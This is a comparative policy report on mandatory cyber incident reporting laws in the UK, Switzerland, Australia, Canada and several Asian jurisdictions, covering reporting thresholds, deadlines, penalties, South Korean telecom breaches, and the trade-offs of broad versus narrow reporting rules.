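A cloud service with a million UK users would reach the first limit after 45 minutes of complete failure. The UK limits are much lower than the EU's 2018 limits, which makes sense for a single country. They also cover stolen data, whereas the test for hospitals, railways and water companies depends on whether the service keeps running.

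That test does not cover an intruder who has not yet disrupted anything. Suppose staff at an English hospital discover on 3 March that criminals have controlled the patient records system for two weeks. Every clinic is open, so the hospital has no duty to report under the NIS Regulations. On 10 March the criminals lock the records and put 60 patients at risk. The 72 hours start then, and the report may not arrive until 13 March, ten days after the hospital found the intruder. Other hospitals using the same software could have spent those ten days checking their own systems.

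The hospital could report voluntarily on 3 March. But a spy who copies records without disrupting a clinic might never trigger the duty to report, as with Salt Typhoon and the US outage rules. The continuity test is probably one reason Ali and Hicks found so few cyberattacks in the reports for 2024.

### What the UK Bill would change

| | NIS Regulations 2018 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
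|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold for essential services | Significant impact on continuity | Also covers incidents that could have a significant impact |
| First notice | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | No separate stage | Within 72 hours |
| Recipient | The regulator, which informs the NCSC | The regulator and the NCSC at the same time |
| Customers | No specific duty to tell them | Data centres, digital providers and managed service providers must tell those likely to be affected |

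The first notice would identify the organisation, the service and the incident. The fuller report would add what the organisation knew about the incident's nature and consequences. In the hospital example, the first notice would be due on 4 March. Sending it directly to the NCSC would also save time, because the regulator would no longer have to pass it on.

The Bill can only lead to an earlier report if the victim has noticed something. If the hospital's staff had not noticed the criminals until the records were locked, the duty to report would have begun on the same date under the new threshold, although the first notice would still have been due two days sooner.

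It is unclear how far the new threshold extends. Clifford Chance (2025) describes an incident under the Bill as an event "having, or capable of having, an adverse effect" on the operation or security of a system. Travers Smith calls the newly covered cases near misses. Read literally, the definition could include an attack that the defences stopped, which is reported only voluntarily under NIS2. The government describes the newly covered cases as harmful breaches with the potential to cause significant impacts, which suggests that the attacker must at least have gained access. Regulators will need to settle this before operators can apply the test, because almost any malicious software is capable of causing harm somewhere.

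The Bill would also cover more companies. The Information Commission would regulate medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT or security. A minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that these companies' deep access to their customers' systems makes them an attractive way in for attackers, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief. Ofcom would regulate data centres above a certain size. Large load controllers, which manage the electricity use of car chargers and other smart appliances, would be covered as part of the energy sector.

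Regulators could also designate individual suppliers as critical. The government's main example is a June 2024 attack on a company that provided pathology services to the National Health Service. The attack led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

The duty to tell customers addresses the same weakness. If criminals break into a managed service provider's systems, its customers need to know so that they can change passwords or cut the connection. But the provider would contact them only after sending its full report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A customer might wait three days or longer, unless its contract required faster notice. US banking rules are stricter and require a bank's supplier to tell it about a serious disruption as soon as possible.

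Customers may also distrust the warning, because a genuine request to change a password looks much like a fraudulent one. In a survey of 1,000 UK adults for Exclaimer, 46 per cent had questioned whether a message was real. Exclaimer sells email services, but its advice to agree a trusted channel before an incident is sensible.

The Bill would still leave the UK with a narrower regime than the EU's. NIS2 covers food, waste water and space, but in the UK these sectors would continue to rely on guidance. Most of the public sector would also stay outside the regime, which critics have repeatedly pointed out, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). A House of Lords committee concluded in November 2026 that the Bill would provide a useful baseline but was limited in scope. The government estimates that the legislation will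 cost less than £150 million a year, and a wider scope would cost more.

### When the UK's new duties might start

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten the UK's cybersecurity. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

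Neither defeat concerned the reporting deadlines, so those will probably survive. But they will not take effect as soon as the Bill becomes law, because incident reporting needs secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act). The government planned to consult on those rules, publish a response and then give companies time to adjust, so the 24-hour duty is unlikely to apply until well into 2027.

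The government added its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that the details will also follow consultation with industry. At the same time, the government proposed limiting international information sharing to Switzerland, the European Economic Area and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

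### The UK's separate ransomware proposals

Between January and April 2025 the UK government consulted on three measures, which it has kept separate from the Bill:

- a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure
- a duty on other victims to tell the government before they pay, so that it could stop a payment that broke the law
- a duty to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and send a fuller report within 28 days.

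Victims would have to report an attack whether or not they paid. The government asked whether this duty should cover the whole economy, and Ali and Hicks note that 63 per cent of respondents favoured including all organisations and individuals. People chose whether to respond, so this is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

In July 2025 the government said it would develop all three measures. None of them changes what an operator must report under the 2018 regulations.

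The payment ban could discourage full reporting. A hospital that had secretly paid to recover its records would admit to breaking the ban if it reported the attack in full. But a hospital that obeyed the ban would have less reason to keep quiet, because it would have no payment to hide.

### Switzerland: a day to report, and a warning before any fine

Since 1 April 2025, Switzerland has required operators of critical infrastructure to report a cyberattack to its National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours. If they lack some details, they have 14 days to complete the report.

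Under the Swiss Information Security Act, an attack is reportable if at least one of these conditions applies:

- It threatens the functioning of the critical infrastructure.
- It has led to the manipulation or leaking of information.
- It went unnoticed for a long time, especially if there are signs that the attacker was preparing further attacks.
- It involves blackmail, threats or coercion.

The intrusion in the hospital example would meet these conditions in more than one way. The attacker's control of the records system threatens the hospital's work even while the clinics stay open, and any copying of records would be enough on its own. The third condition is unusual because it treats the time an attacker spends in a network as a sign of seriousness. A long intrusion may do no visible damage, but it gives the attacker time to learn how the system works.

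The Swiss duty covers only deliberate attacks. If a faulty update cut off a Swiss water company's control room, the company would not have to report it under this law, but a UK water company might. Swiss operators do, however, need to work out within a day whether they are dealing with an attack.

Switzerland delayed fines until 1 October 2025, which gave operators six months to get used to the system. By late September they had filed 164 reports, according to the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025). The reports came from banks, energy companies and public authorities, as well as sectors that the UK regulations leave out, such as food and the media.

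The maximum fine is CHF 100,000, but the centre cannot seek one simply because an operator missed the deadline. If it has evidence of an unreported attack, it must first contact the operator. If the operator does not respond, the centre issues an order, and it can file a criminal complaint only if the operator ignores the order too. For example, if the centre learns from a newspaper that an energy company failed to report an attack, the company can still avoid a fine by reporting it when the centre calls.

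The fine is therefore a penalty for refusing to cooperate, and it is much smaller than the fines under NIS2. This approach suits a centre that depends on operators' trust. But it gives a company little financial reason to report an attack it expects nobody else to discover, because the company will always get another chance to report.

### Australia: two deadlines and a report on ransom payments

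Australia sets a shorter reporting deadline for incidents that have disrupted an essential service than for other incidents. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including food and higher education, and its incident reporting duties have applied since 2022. The Cyber Security Act 2024 has required reports of ransom payments since 30 May 2025.

| What has happened | Deadline |
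|---|---|
| An incident has materially disrupted essential goods or services | 12 hours after becoming aware |
| An incident has affected, or is likely to affect, the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical asset | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| The organisation has paid a ransom, or someone has paid on its behalf | 72 hours after the payment, or after learning of it |

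Operators report incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. They can make the first report by phone and follow up in writing, within 84 hours for a critical incident and 48 hours for any other. The 72-hour duty also covers imminent incidents, so it extends further than the duty under NIS2.

Suppose a water utility finds at 09:00 on Monday that ransomware has locked its billing system. The water supply is unaffected, so the report is due by 09:00 on Thursday. At 20:00 on Monday, the utility learns that the attack has spread to the pumps and cut off a town. It now has 12 hours to report, until 08:00 on Tuesday. If it pays the criminals at 10:00 on Wednesday, it must report the payment by 10:00 on Saturday.

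Having two deadlines lets the government learn of emergencies quickly without demanding the same speed for every infected computer. But the victim must classify the incident while it is still changing, and the meaning of "materially" is open to dispute. A cautious utility can avoid the problem by reporting everything within 12 hours.

The payment duty covers operators that already report under the 2018 Act, as well as most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, whether or not they run critical infrastructure. They must describe the attack, the demand, the payment and their communications with the criminals. Payments include gifts, services and other benefits as well as money.

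Australia will therefore learn about payments by many ordinary companies, but a company outside critical infrastructure that refuses to pay does not have to report under this law. The UK's proposal would also cover refusals, which a government needs to count to work out what share of victims pay. A limited-use rule restricts what the Australian government may do with the payment reports.

The 2024 Act also set up the Cyber Incident Review Board to examine serious incidents once the emergency is over. The board may review an incident that seriously harmed Australia's security or stability, involved new or complex methods, or caused serious public concern. It asks organisations for information first and can then compel them to produce documents. It publishes its findings without the sensitive details.

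The reviews are "no-fault", meaning the board cannot assign blame or decide who is legally liable. Air accident investigators work in a similar way. An engineer is more likely to explain why a warning went unread if the report will not name a culprit. The protection is limited because a regulator can still investigate the same attack separately. The minister must approve each review's terms of reference, which could make it harder for the board to examine the government's own mistakes.

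The United States had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon. Australia's board has a firmer legal basis because an act of Parliament created it.

### Canada's bill

Canada's first attempt at a cross-sector law, Bill C-26, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The government reintroduced it that June as Bill C-8, which had reached a House of Commons committee by October 2025. The bill's Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act would cover federally regulated telecoms, banking, energy and transport. Operators would have to report incidents that interfere, or may interfere, with vital services or the systems behind them. Regulations would set the deadline at no more than 72 hours.

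### What each country tried

Of the four countries, only Australia has given a standing board the job of investigating why serious attacks succeeded. It also stands out for varying the reporting deadline according to the harm caused. Switzerland is experimenting with a reporting condition based on how long an attacker went unnoticed, and with a guaranteed warning before a fine. The UK Bill would make service providers warn their customers directly, and the separate payment ban would go further than anything in the other three regimes. Canada's bill would, unusually, require an operator to report to the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, before notifying its own regulator.

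## How do India, China and other Asian jurisdictions run theirs?

Several Asian governments require a first report within hours. India's rule covers almost every organisation, while Singapore's covers only the owners of designated critical systems.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | First deadline | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Companies, service providers, data centres and government bodies | 6 hours | June 2022 |
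| China | Any network operator with an incident above the lowest grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for others | November 2025 |
| South Korea | Telecom and online service providers | 24 hours | August 2024 |
| Singapore | Owners of designated critical systems | 2 hours | 2018 |
| Hong Kong | Designated critical infrastructure operators | 12 hours if serious, 48 if not | January 2026 |
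| Japan | Designated infrastructure companies | Left to ministerial rules | 2026 |

### India: six hours for 20 types of incident

India's national CSIRT, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued its rules on 28 April 2022 in *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. Organisations must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The earlier rule required a report "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*.

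A company may have very little time to check an outsider's claim, because the reporting deadline can run from when the outsider tells the company. If a researcher tells a company at 23:00 that its customer database is open to the internet, and the researcher is right, the report is due by 05:00.

The directions list 20 types of reportable incident, up from 11 under the previous rules, as Linklaters' *India* points out. They include:

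- attacks on critical infrastructure and industrial control systems
- data breaches and data leaks
- targeted scanning or probing of critical networks
- phishing and identity theft
- fake mobile apps
- unauthorised access to social media accounts
- suspicious activity affecting cloud, blockchain or artificial intelligence systems.

The list sets no minimum number of users affected, length of outage or financial loss. Read literally, it requires a company to report a hijacked social media account within six hours, the same deadline as for an attack on a power station. It also covers some failed attacks, since a scan of a critical network counts even if the firewall blocks it.

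CERT-In said in the directions that organisations sometimes could not supply the information it needed to analyse an incident, so it ordered them to keep logs from all their systems for a rolling 180 days, within India. They must hand these over with an incident report or on request. They must also set their clocks by official time servers or equivalent sources. If two victims' clocks differ by ten minutes, analysts cannot easily tell which was attacked first.

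Cloud, data centre and virtual private network (VPN) companies must also keep customers' names, addresses and other details for at least five years after they leave. VPN companies, which sell privacy, strongly opposed this duty, and several removed their servers from India.

Violating the directions can bring up to a year in prison, a fine, or both under the Information Technology Act. In 2023 Parliament raised the maximum fine from 100,000 rupees to 10 million (about $120,000 at the time).

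The Internet Society's *Internet Impact Brief* (2022) emphasised that India's reporting duty applied to all entities and any cyber incident. In May 2022, eleven industry groups from India's main trading partners asked CERT-In to allow 72 hours for reporting instead of six. They also asked it to remove probes and scans from the list of reportable incidents because these happen every day.

CERT-In kept the six-hour deadline but answered some of the objections in published FAQs. It limited the deadline to data breaches, severe attacks on public information infrastructure, large-scale or very frequent incidents, and incidents affecting people's safety. A company could send what it knew within six hours and add the rest within a reasonable time. It could also store logs abroad if it could still produce them for CERT-In.

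CERT-In responded to the complaint that it had not consulted enough by saying that it had held discussions with industry over time and a further consultation in March 2022, according to TaxGuru's copy of *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*. The March consultation came only a few weeks before CERT-In issued the final text.

These answers make the regime more workable but do not amend the directions. A company that relies on them to leave a minor phishing attack unreported has to trust that CERT-In will interpret the law the same way. CERT-In did formally extend the deadline for small businesses to comply, to 25 September 2022. Cloud and VPN companies got the same extension for verifying customer details.

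India's telecom rules, issued in November 2024, set the same six-hour deadline for a first report to the government and require further details, including the number of users affected, within 24 hours.

### China: a national scale of severity

China requires fast reports but sets much clearer thresholds than India. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates both cybersecurity and online content, published its national reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), China's cybersecurity and data laws already contained the main reporting duties, and the new measures specify how to carry them out.

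China's reporting rules apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including foreign companies. They cover accidents and software faults as well as attacks. Operators must grade each incident on a four-level scale and report all but the lowest grade, "general". The table shows the main numerical tests for the other three grades. An incident needs to meet only one test to qualify for a grade.

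| What has happened | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Disruption to water, power, transport, shopping or other daily needs | 100,000 people, or 30% of a city | 1 million people, or 50% of a city | 10 million people, or 50% of a province |
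| Leak of personal information | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Harmful content on a hacked site's home page | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |

Most of these figures come from the translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). It lists the daily-needs threshold for the middle grade as 10 million people, the same as for the top grade. TechRadar's *The countdown is on* lists it as 1 million, which is probably correct because it fits the rest of the scale.

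The tests for harmful content reflect the CAC's role in controlling what people read online. If hackers put illegal text on a small shop's home page for half an hour, the shop may have to report it even if it loses no money or data. A retailer that leaks 900,000 customers' records would not meet the personal information test, although it might meet another or have duties under privacy law.

In China, critical infrastructure operators have one hour to tell both the police and the department that oversees their sector. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cybersecurity office, and all other operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's official answers, in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), also mention a half-hour limit within which the sector departments must pass reports of the two highest grades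 to national authorities.

A metro company whose critical control system stops for 12 minutes therefore has an hour to report, even though trains may be running again before the report is due. This threshold is low, but the company can tell whether it has been met by timing the outage, whereas Indian companies have no such numerical threshold.

If the operator does not yet know the cause or the likely consequences, its first report can cover just the affected systems, what happened and how the operator has responded. For ransomware, the first report must also give the amount demanded, the payment method and the deadline. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives operators 24 hours to supply the rest, but Morgan Lewis mentions no fixed limit. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must send a review of the damage, the lessons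 and who was responsible.

Operators' contracts must also require outside security and maintenance firms to tell them about incidents promptly. The CAC accepts reports by phone, website, email, fax and WeChat.

The measures leave the size of fines to other laws. Under the old scale in the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, fines for breaking the article that contains the duty to report went up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum for security failures to 10 million yuan, but only where the consequences are especially serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

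Operators and responsible individuals face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report causes major harm. An operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This gives careful companies more reason to report than companies that neglected their defences, because reporting on time is only one of the conditions for leniency.

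### South Korea: the telecom breaches of 2025

South Korea once required companies to report cyber incidents "immediately" but set no clear time limit, so some reported late or not at all, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Intrusion Correction Order Noncompliance Subject to Up to 30 Million KRW*. A revised Network Act therefore required telecom and online service providers to report incidents within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, starting on 14 August 2024. A separate law on critical information infrastructure also requires reports but sets no precise deadline, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

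SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, soon missed the new deadline. Its staff found malware late on 18 April 2025, but the company did not report it until the afternoon of 20 April, about 41 hours later. Kan (2025) reported in *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in SK Telecom data breach* that attackers had stolen nearly 27 million subscriber identity numbers, which identify customers to the mobile network.

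The missed deadline mattered much less than SK Telecom's earlier failure to detect the break-in, which investigators traced to August 2021. Even an on-time report in April 2025 would have reached the government more than three and a half years after the attackers got in. The company had a chance to find the break-in on 23 February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025), staff dealt with the problem internally, told no authority and checked only one of the server's six logs.

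Staff at KT, another large carrier, did detect malware on 43 servers between March and July 2024, but the company did not report it, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report*. The 24-hour limit had not yet taken effect, but KT was already required to report immediately.

KT asked Trend Micro, a security company, to update its antivirus software. Trend Micro then announced that attackers had targeted a Korean telecom company but did not name its client, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KT again in hot water with gov't*. A private supplier had therefore warned other companies, while the government did not know which network to inspect.

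The concealment came to light only after a different crime, mobile payment fraud. In September 2025, KT studied the call records of customers who had lost money to the fraud and found that criminals had connected unauthorised femtocells (small base stations normally used to improve indoor coverage) to its network. A joint team of officials and private experts then checked 33,000 servers and found 94 infected with 103 types of malware, compared with 33 types at SK Telecom, according to Daum's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident*.

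KT had also reported the femtocell attack late and misled the authorities about when it disposed of servers, according to MLex's (2025) summary of the interim findings. The third large carrier, LG Uplus, reinstalled or discarded servers that investigators needed to examine, and the science ministry referred the case to the police.

A company that hid a breach risked little extra punishment, because the maximum fine for failing to report was 30 million won (about $20,000). Disclosing a breach could cost far more. The government concluded that SK Telecom's negligence entitled customers to leave without paying termination fees, and the privacy regulator fined the company about 135 billion won.

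Suppose a breach would cost a company 50 billion won in bad publicity, fines and lost customers if anyone learned of it. The company loses that amount if it reports the breach, and 50.03 billion if it hides the breach and the government finds out. On these figures, hiding is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds 99.9 per cent. Executives might also fear a scandal over the concealment, which would add to the cost, but the extra fine of 30 million won hardly affects the decision. Shortening the reporting deadline from 24 hours to six would not affect it either.

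### What South Korea changed

South Korea's National Assembly amended the Network Act in March 2026, and the changes took effect on 1 October. The reporting deadline stayed at 24 hours. The government can now investigate signs of an intrusion without waiting for the company to report one, which is the most useful reform for finding concealed breaches. A 15-member committee advises on whether an investigation is needed.

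The amended law also:

- raises the fines for late reports and deliberate failures to report
- requires companies to tell affected users promptly about certain incidents
- allows a surcharge of up to 3 per cent of related revenue if a company has two or more incidents within five years through intent or gross negligence
- adds a daily charge for companies that ignore correction orders or refuse to hand over documents.

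According to 방 (2026), in *CISO 직위 임원 격상"...개정 정보통신망법·시행령 10월 1일 시행*, the charge for each day a company delays handing over documents is only 0.02 per cent of its average daily revenue. A company with revenue of 10 billion won a day would pay 2 million won (less than $1,500) a day, or 60 million won for a month's delay.

The 3 per cent surcharge is large enough to matter, since the same company could owe about 110 billion won if its whole annual revenue of 3.65 trillion won counted as related. But the surcharge punishes repeated breaches, not failure to report them, so a negligent company that has already reported one incident has a new reason to hide the next. The reform will work only if investigators find hidden breaches often enough to outweigh that incentive. Chambers' *Amendments to the Network Act Passed by the National Assembly* predicts that a company's remedial work and security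 spending will influence the penalty, which would give companies some reward for reporting and repairing a breach.

The government has also started to enforce the deadline more visibly. *과기정통부 "티빙 지연신고 과태료 계획"…IITP 해킹엔 "매우 송구* (서, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a vice minister told parliament that the science ministry planned to fine the streaming service Tving for taking more than 24 hours to report a leak. That leak came before the new penalties took effect, as did the other 2026 breaches that ETNews' *[ET시론] 침해 '예방'의 가치, 제대로 매겨져 있는가* (2026) cited as evidence that incidents were continuing despite tighter rules. After only two months, it is too early to tell whether the amended law has made Korean companies more candid.

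### Singapore: two hours for designated systems

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of critical information infrastructure to notify the Cyber Security Agency within two hours of becoming aware of a reportable incident. They can provide fuller details later. The government designates which computer systems the rule covers, across 11 sectors that include energy, water, banking and healthcare.

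Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to a designated system, malicious software running on it, and attacks that stop it working. The duty also covers connected systems under the owner's control, since an intruder may enter through them first. An owner that fails to report without a reasonable excuse can face a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

The two-hour deadline is shorter than India's six hours, but it applies to far fewer organisations. Each owner learns in advance that its system is on the list, so it can have staff and a form ready, whereas a small Indian company may learn about its deadline only after an attack.

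### Hong Kong: a deadline that depends on the harm

Hong Kong's Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers operators that the authorities designate in eight sectors, including energy, banking, transport and healthcare, along with some other important sites such as major sports venues.

In Hong Kong, a designated operator has 12 hours to report an incident that has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, the infrastructure's core function. It has 48 hours to report any other incident that harms the security of a critical computer system. In both cases, it must also submit a written report within 14 days of becoming aware of the incident. This resembles Australia's system, but Hong Kong's 12-hour deadline also covers disruption that is only likely.

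Under Hong Kong's ordinance, if an intruder reaches a power company's control system but has not cut any power, the company must decide whether disruption is likely. It has 12 hours to report the intrusion if so, and 48 hours if not. The ordinance covers only unauthorised acts, so the company would not have to report a power cut caused by a faulty update. The organisation, rather than its staff, faces a fine of up to HK$5 million (about $640,000) for failing to report.

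### Japan: reporting as part of active cyber defence

Japan passed active cyber defence legislation in May 2025. It lets the government analyse some internet traffic for signs of attacks, and the police and armed forces disable servers that attackers are using. Incident reports from infrastructure companies are meant to help officials find those servers.

The duty applies to companies the government has designated in sectors such as electricity, railways, finance and telecoms. They must also register important computer systems, so that officials know which companies to warn about a newly discovered flaw. When a company learns of a break-in or an event that could lead to one, it must report it to the minister for its sector and the prime minister. The law leaves the timing and content of reports to ministerial rules.

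Parliament required the reporting duty to begin within 18 months of the law's promulgation on 23 May 2025, or by late November 2026. The deadline for the powers to analyse internet traffic is in 2027. For the first year or so, officials will therefore have companies' reports but not all the traffic data they are meant to use with them.

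## Which incidents should count, and how soon should they be reported?

If an intruder copies a hospital's records without disrupting its clinics, the hospital could have to report the incident within six hours in India and within 24 hours in most of the EU. It would not have to report it under the UK's current test, which depends on whether the incident disrupts service. These differences come partly from the reporting threshold and partly from the event that starts the deadline. Waiting for that event can delay a report by more days than the deadline allows.

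### Four kinds of threshold

Lawmakers can base the reporting threshold on the harm an incident has caused, the harm it could cause, the type of incident, or a fixed number such as users affected. Most laws combine these tests.

Under an actual-harm test, such as CIRCIA's or the UK's, a company reports only incidents that have already caused harm. Staff can usually see that a service has stopped, and they don't have to report attacks that achieve nothing. But the company may also have no duty to report an intruder who is still preparing an attack, even though a warning would help others most at that stage.

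NIS2's potential-harm test covers that intruder but requires the company to predict harm. *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2023) argues that the test makes the decision easier, because the company no longer has to establish whether harm occurred. In March 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, German data protection authorities disagreed about who had to report. Bavaria's authority demanded a report from organisations that had not installed Microsoft's fix within a week, even if nobody had broken in.

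A potential-harm test would avoid some disputes over whether an attacker had read the emails. But companies would still have to judge how much damage the attacker could have done, and a skilled attacker could do a great deal of harm from almost any email server.

Lists of incident types, such as India's, are quick to apply because staff can often recognise an attack such as ransomware long before they know what it has damaged. However, the type of attack is a poor guide to its severity. ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop* (2024), a European cybersecurity association's summary of industry views, reports that companies opposed thresholds based on types such as ransomware because victims can sometimes stop these attacks immediately. A list can also omit new techniques. Officials can add a catch-all category, as TSA did for pipelines, but companies then need another test to decide what falls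 into it.

Fixed numerical thresholds are the most consistent test, provided the company can measure incidents against them and officials have set them sensibly. National authorities told a review for the European Commission that hardly any incident had reached the NIS1 thresholds in two years. Schmitz-Berndt found that Luxembourg's main NIS regulator had received no reports by December 2021, although the country is the legal home of many international digital providers, including several Amazon companies.

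Companies may also lack the numbers when they need them. ECSO points out that cloud providers often cannot see how many people use a customer's service, and that companies struggle to estimate financial losses in their first assessment. A single threshold also doesn't suit every industry, but if each industry has its own, a company with several kinds of service must check several thresholds, and analysts cannot easily compare the reports.

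According to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), a 2023 US government report proposed requiring companies to report incidents that they were still investigating, but not data breaches in which adequate encryption protected the data. This combination is useful because it would excuse companies from reporting when they have good evidence that the data was safe, but not when they are merely uncertain.

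### Silent intrusions and near misses

In a silent intrusion, an attacker has entered a system without visibly disrupting anything. The case for mandatory reporting of these intrusions is strong because the attacker may still be active and may be using the same method elsewhere.

An actual-harm law can cover these intrusions if it treats access itself as harm. CISA says persistent unauthorised access would typically be a substantial loss of confidentiality under CIRCIA. Even brief access could qualify if the intruder reached a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts and passwords. Switzerland similarly requires reports of attacks that went unnoticed for a long time. But whatever the threshold, operators cannot report intruders they have not found, as SK Telecom's undetected breach showed.

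Near misses are harder to define. *Regulating Cyber Incidents* (Marotta and Madnick) compares them to two aircraft that come too close without colliding. Air traffic controllers can measure that distance, but security teams have no equivalent measure for a phishing email that an employee almost opened.

Even before NIS2, German law, unlike CIRCIA, covered some attacks that an operator's defences had stopped. Lawmakers excluded spam and common malware that standard antivirus programs detect. An incident could be significant if the operator needed extra staff or outside help to deal with it. Operators were also supposed to consider whether a report could warn others in time.

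That last question comes closest to the purpose of a warning system, but it is a poor legal threshold. As Schmitz-Berndt acknowledges, a flaw in commercial software will usually affect other companies too, so operators could have to report almost every new flaw they find.

The EU debated this problem while drafting NIS2. The Commission wanted companies to report significant cyber threats as well as incidents. Bart Groothuis, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, objected that a medium-sized or large company might face tens or even hundreds of such threats a day. Parliament also wanted to remove the duty to report incidents that had caused no harm. The final text kept that duty but let companies choose whether to tell the authorities about threats and near misses.

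Schmitz-Berndt doubts that reports of potential harm would overwhelm the authorities. Germany and France already required them, yet the German authority received only 419 reports from operators in the year to May 2020, and the French authority received 2,287 in 2020. These figures show that a broad legal duty need not produce an overwhelming number of reports, but not how many there would be if every company complied. Schmitz-Berndt takes low totals across Europe as a sign that companies are reluctant to report.

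Some near misses are still worth reporting. Suppose a bank runs a honeypot, a decoy system that lets its staff study attackers safely. An attacker breaks in with a new method and does no damage, but the method would work on a real system at another bank. The first bank has useful information and little to be embarrassed about, so it may well share it voluntarily. A 24-hour legal deadline for every blocked attack would be hard to justify. If officials also want statistics, they could ask for a periodic summary, like the annual one the FCC planned to accept for small data breaches.

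### What does a broader threshold cost?

Suppose an agency has to choose between a broad threshold and a narrow one. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

| | Broad threshold | Narrow threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share containing a warning useful to others | 2% | 12% |
| Useful warnings | 200 | 120 |
| Analysts' time, at two hours a report | 20,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

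The broad threshold produces 80 more useful warnings than the narrow one but takes analysts 18,000 more hours, or 225 hours per additional warning. Only about one in 113 of the additional reports contains a useful warning.

Whether the additional reports are worthwhile depends first on what the warnings can prevent. Suppose an analyst costs $100 an hour and each report costs the company that sends it $1,000. The 9,000 additional reports would then cost the agency $1.8 million and companies $9 million, or $135,000 for each additional warning. If one warning in five prevented a $1 million loss, the average warning would be worth $200,000, which would justify the broad threshold. The narrow threshold would be better if only one in ten did, because the average warning would then be worth $100,000.

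On these assumptions, companies bear five-sixths of the additional cost, so debates about whether an agency can handle the volume of reports leave out most of it.

The agency's capacity to read reports matters too. Five analysts, each spending 1,600 hours a year on this, could read 4,000 reports in total. If they chose at random from the 10,000, they would find about 80 useful warnings, fewer than the 120 they would find under the narrow threshold. Finding 120 this way would take 12,000 hours, or seven and a half analysts.

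Good sorting could reverse this result. If software picked out 3,000 reports that contained 180 of the 200 useful warnings, the same five analysts could read them all in 6,000 hours. An agency could test such software on old reports whose value it already knows.

It would also need to know what was in the 80 lost warnings. If half of them repeated warnings from the other 120, each of the 40 new ones would take 450 hours. But if many described silent intrusions, they might be the most valuable warnings, because other companies would still have time to act.

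If each report takes two hours to read, the roughly 72 reports a day that CISA expects would take about 53,000 hours a year, or 33 full-time analysts. Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities* predicts that companies would send far more reports than CISA expects. If they sent three times as many, CISA would need about 100 analysts.

### Why the clock trigger can matter more than the deadline

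Suppose monitoring software at a power company flags an odd login at 09:00 on Monday 1 June. By 17:00, staff believe someone has stolen an administrator's password and taken control of the domain controller. On Wednesday morning, system logs make them reasonably certain. The company takes ten days to understand the intrusion fully, and its managers formally decide on Thursday 11 June that it is serious.

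| Clock trigger | When it happens | When a 72-hour report is due |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the first sign | Monday 1 June, 09:00 | Thursday 4 June, 09:00 |
| Reasonable belief | Monday 1 June, 17:00 | Thursday 4 June, 17:00 |
| Awareness, meaning reasonable certainty | Wednesday 3 June, 09:00 | Saturday 6 June, 09:00 |
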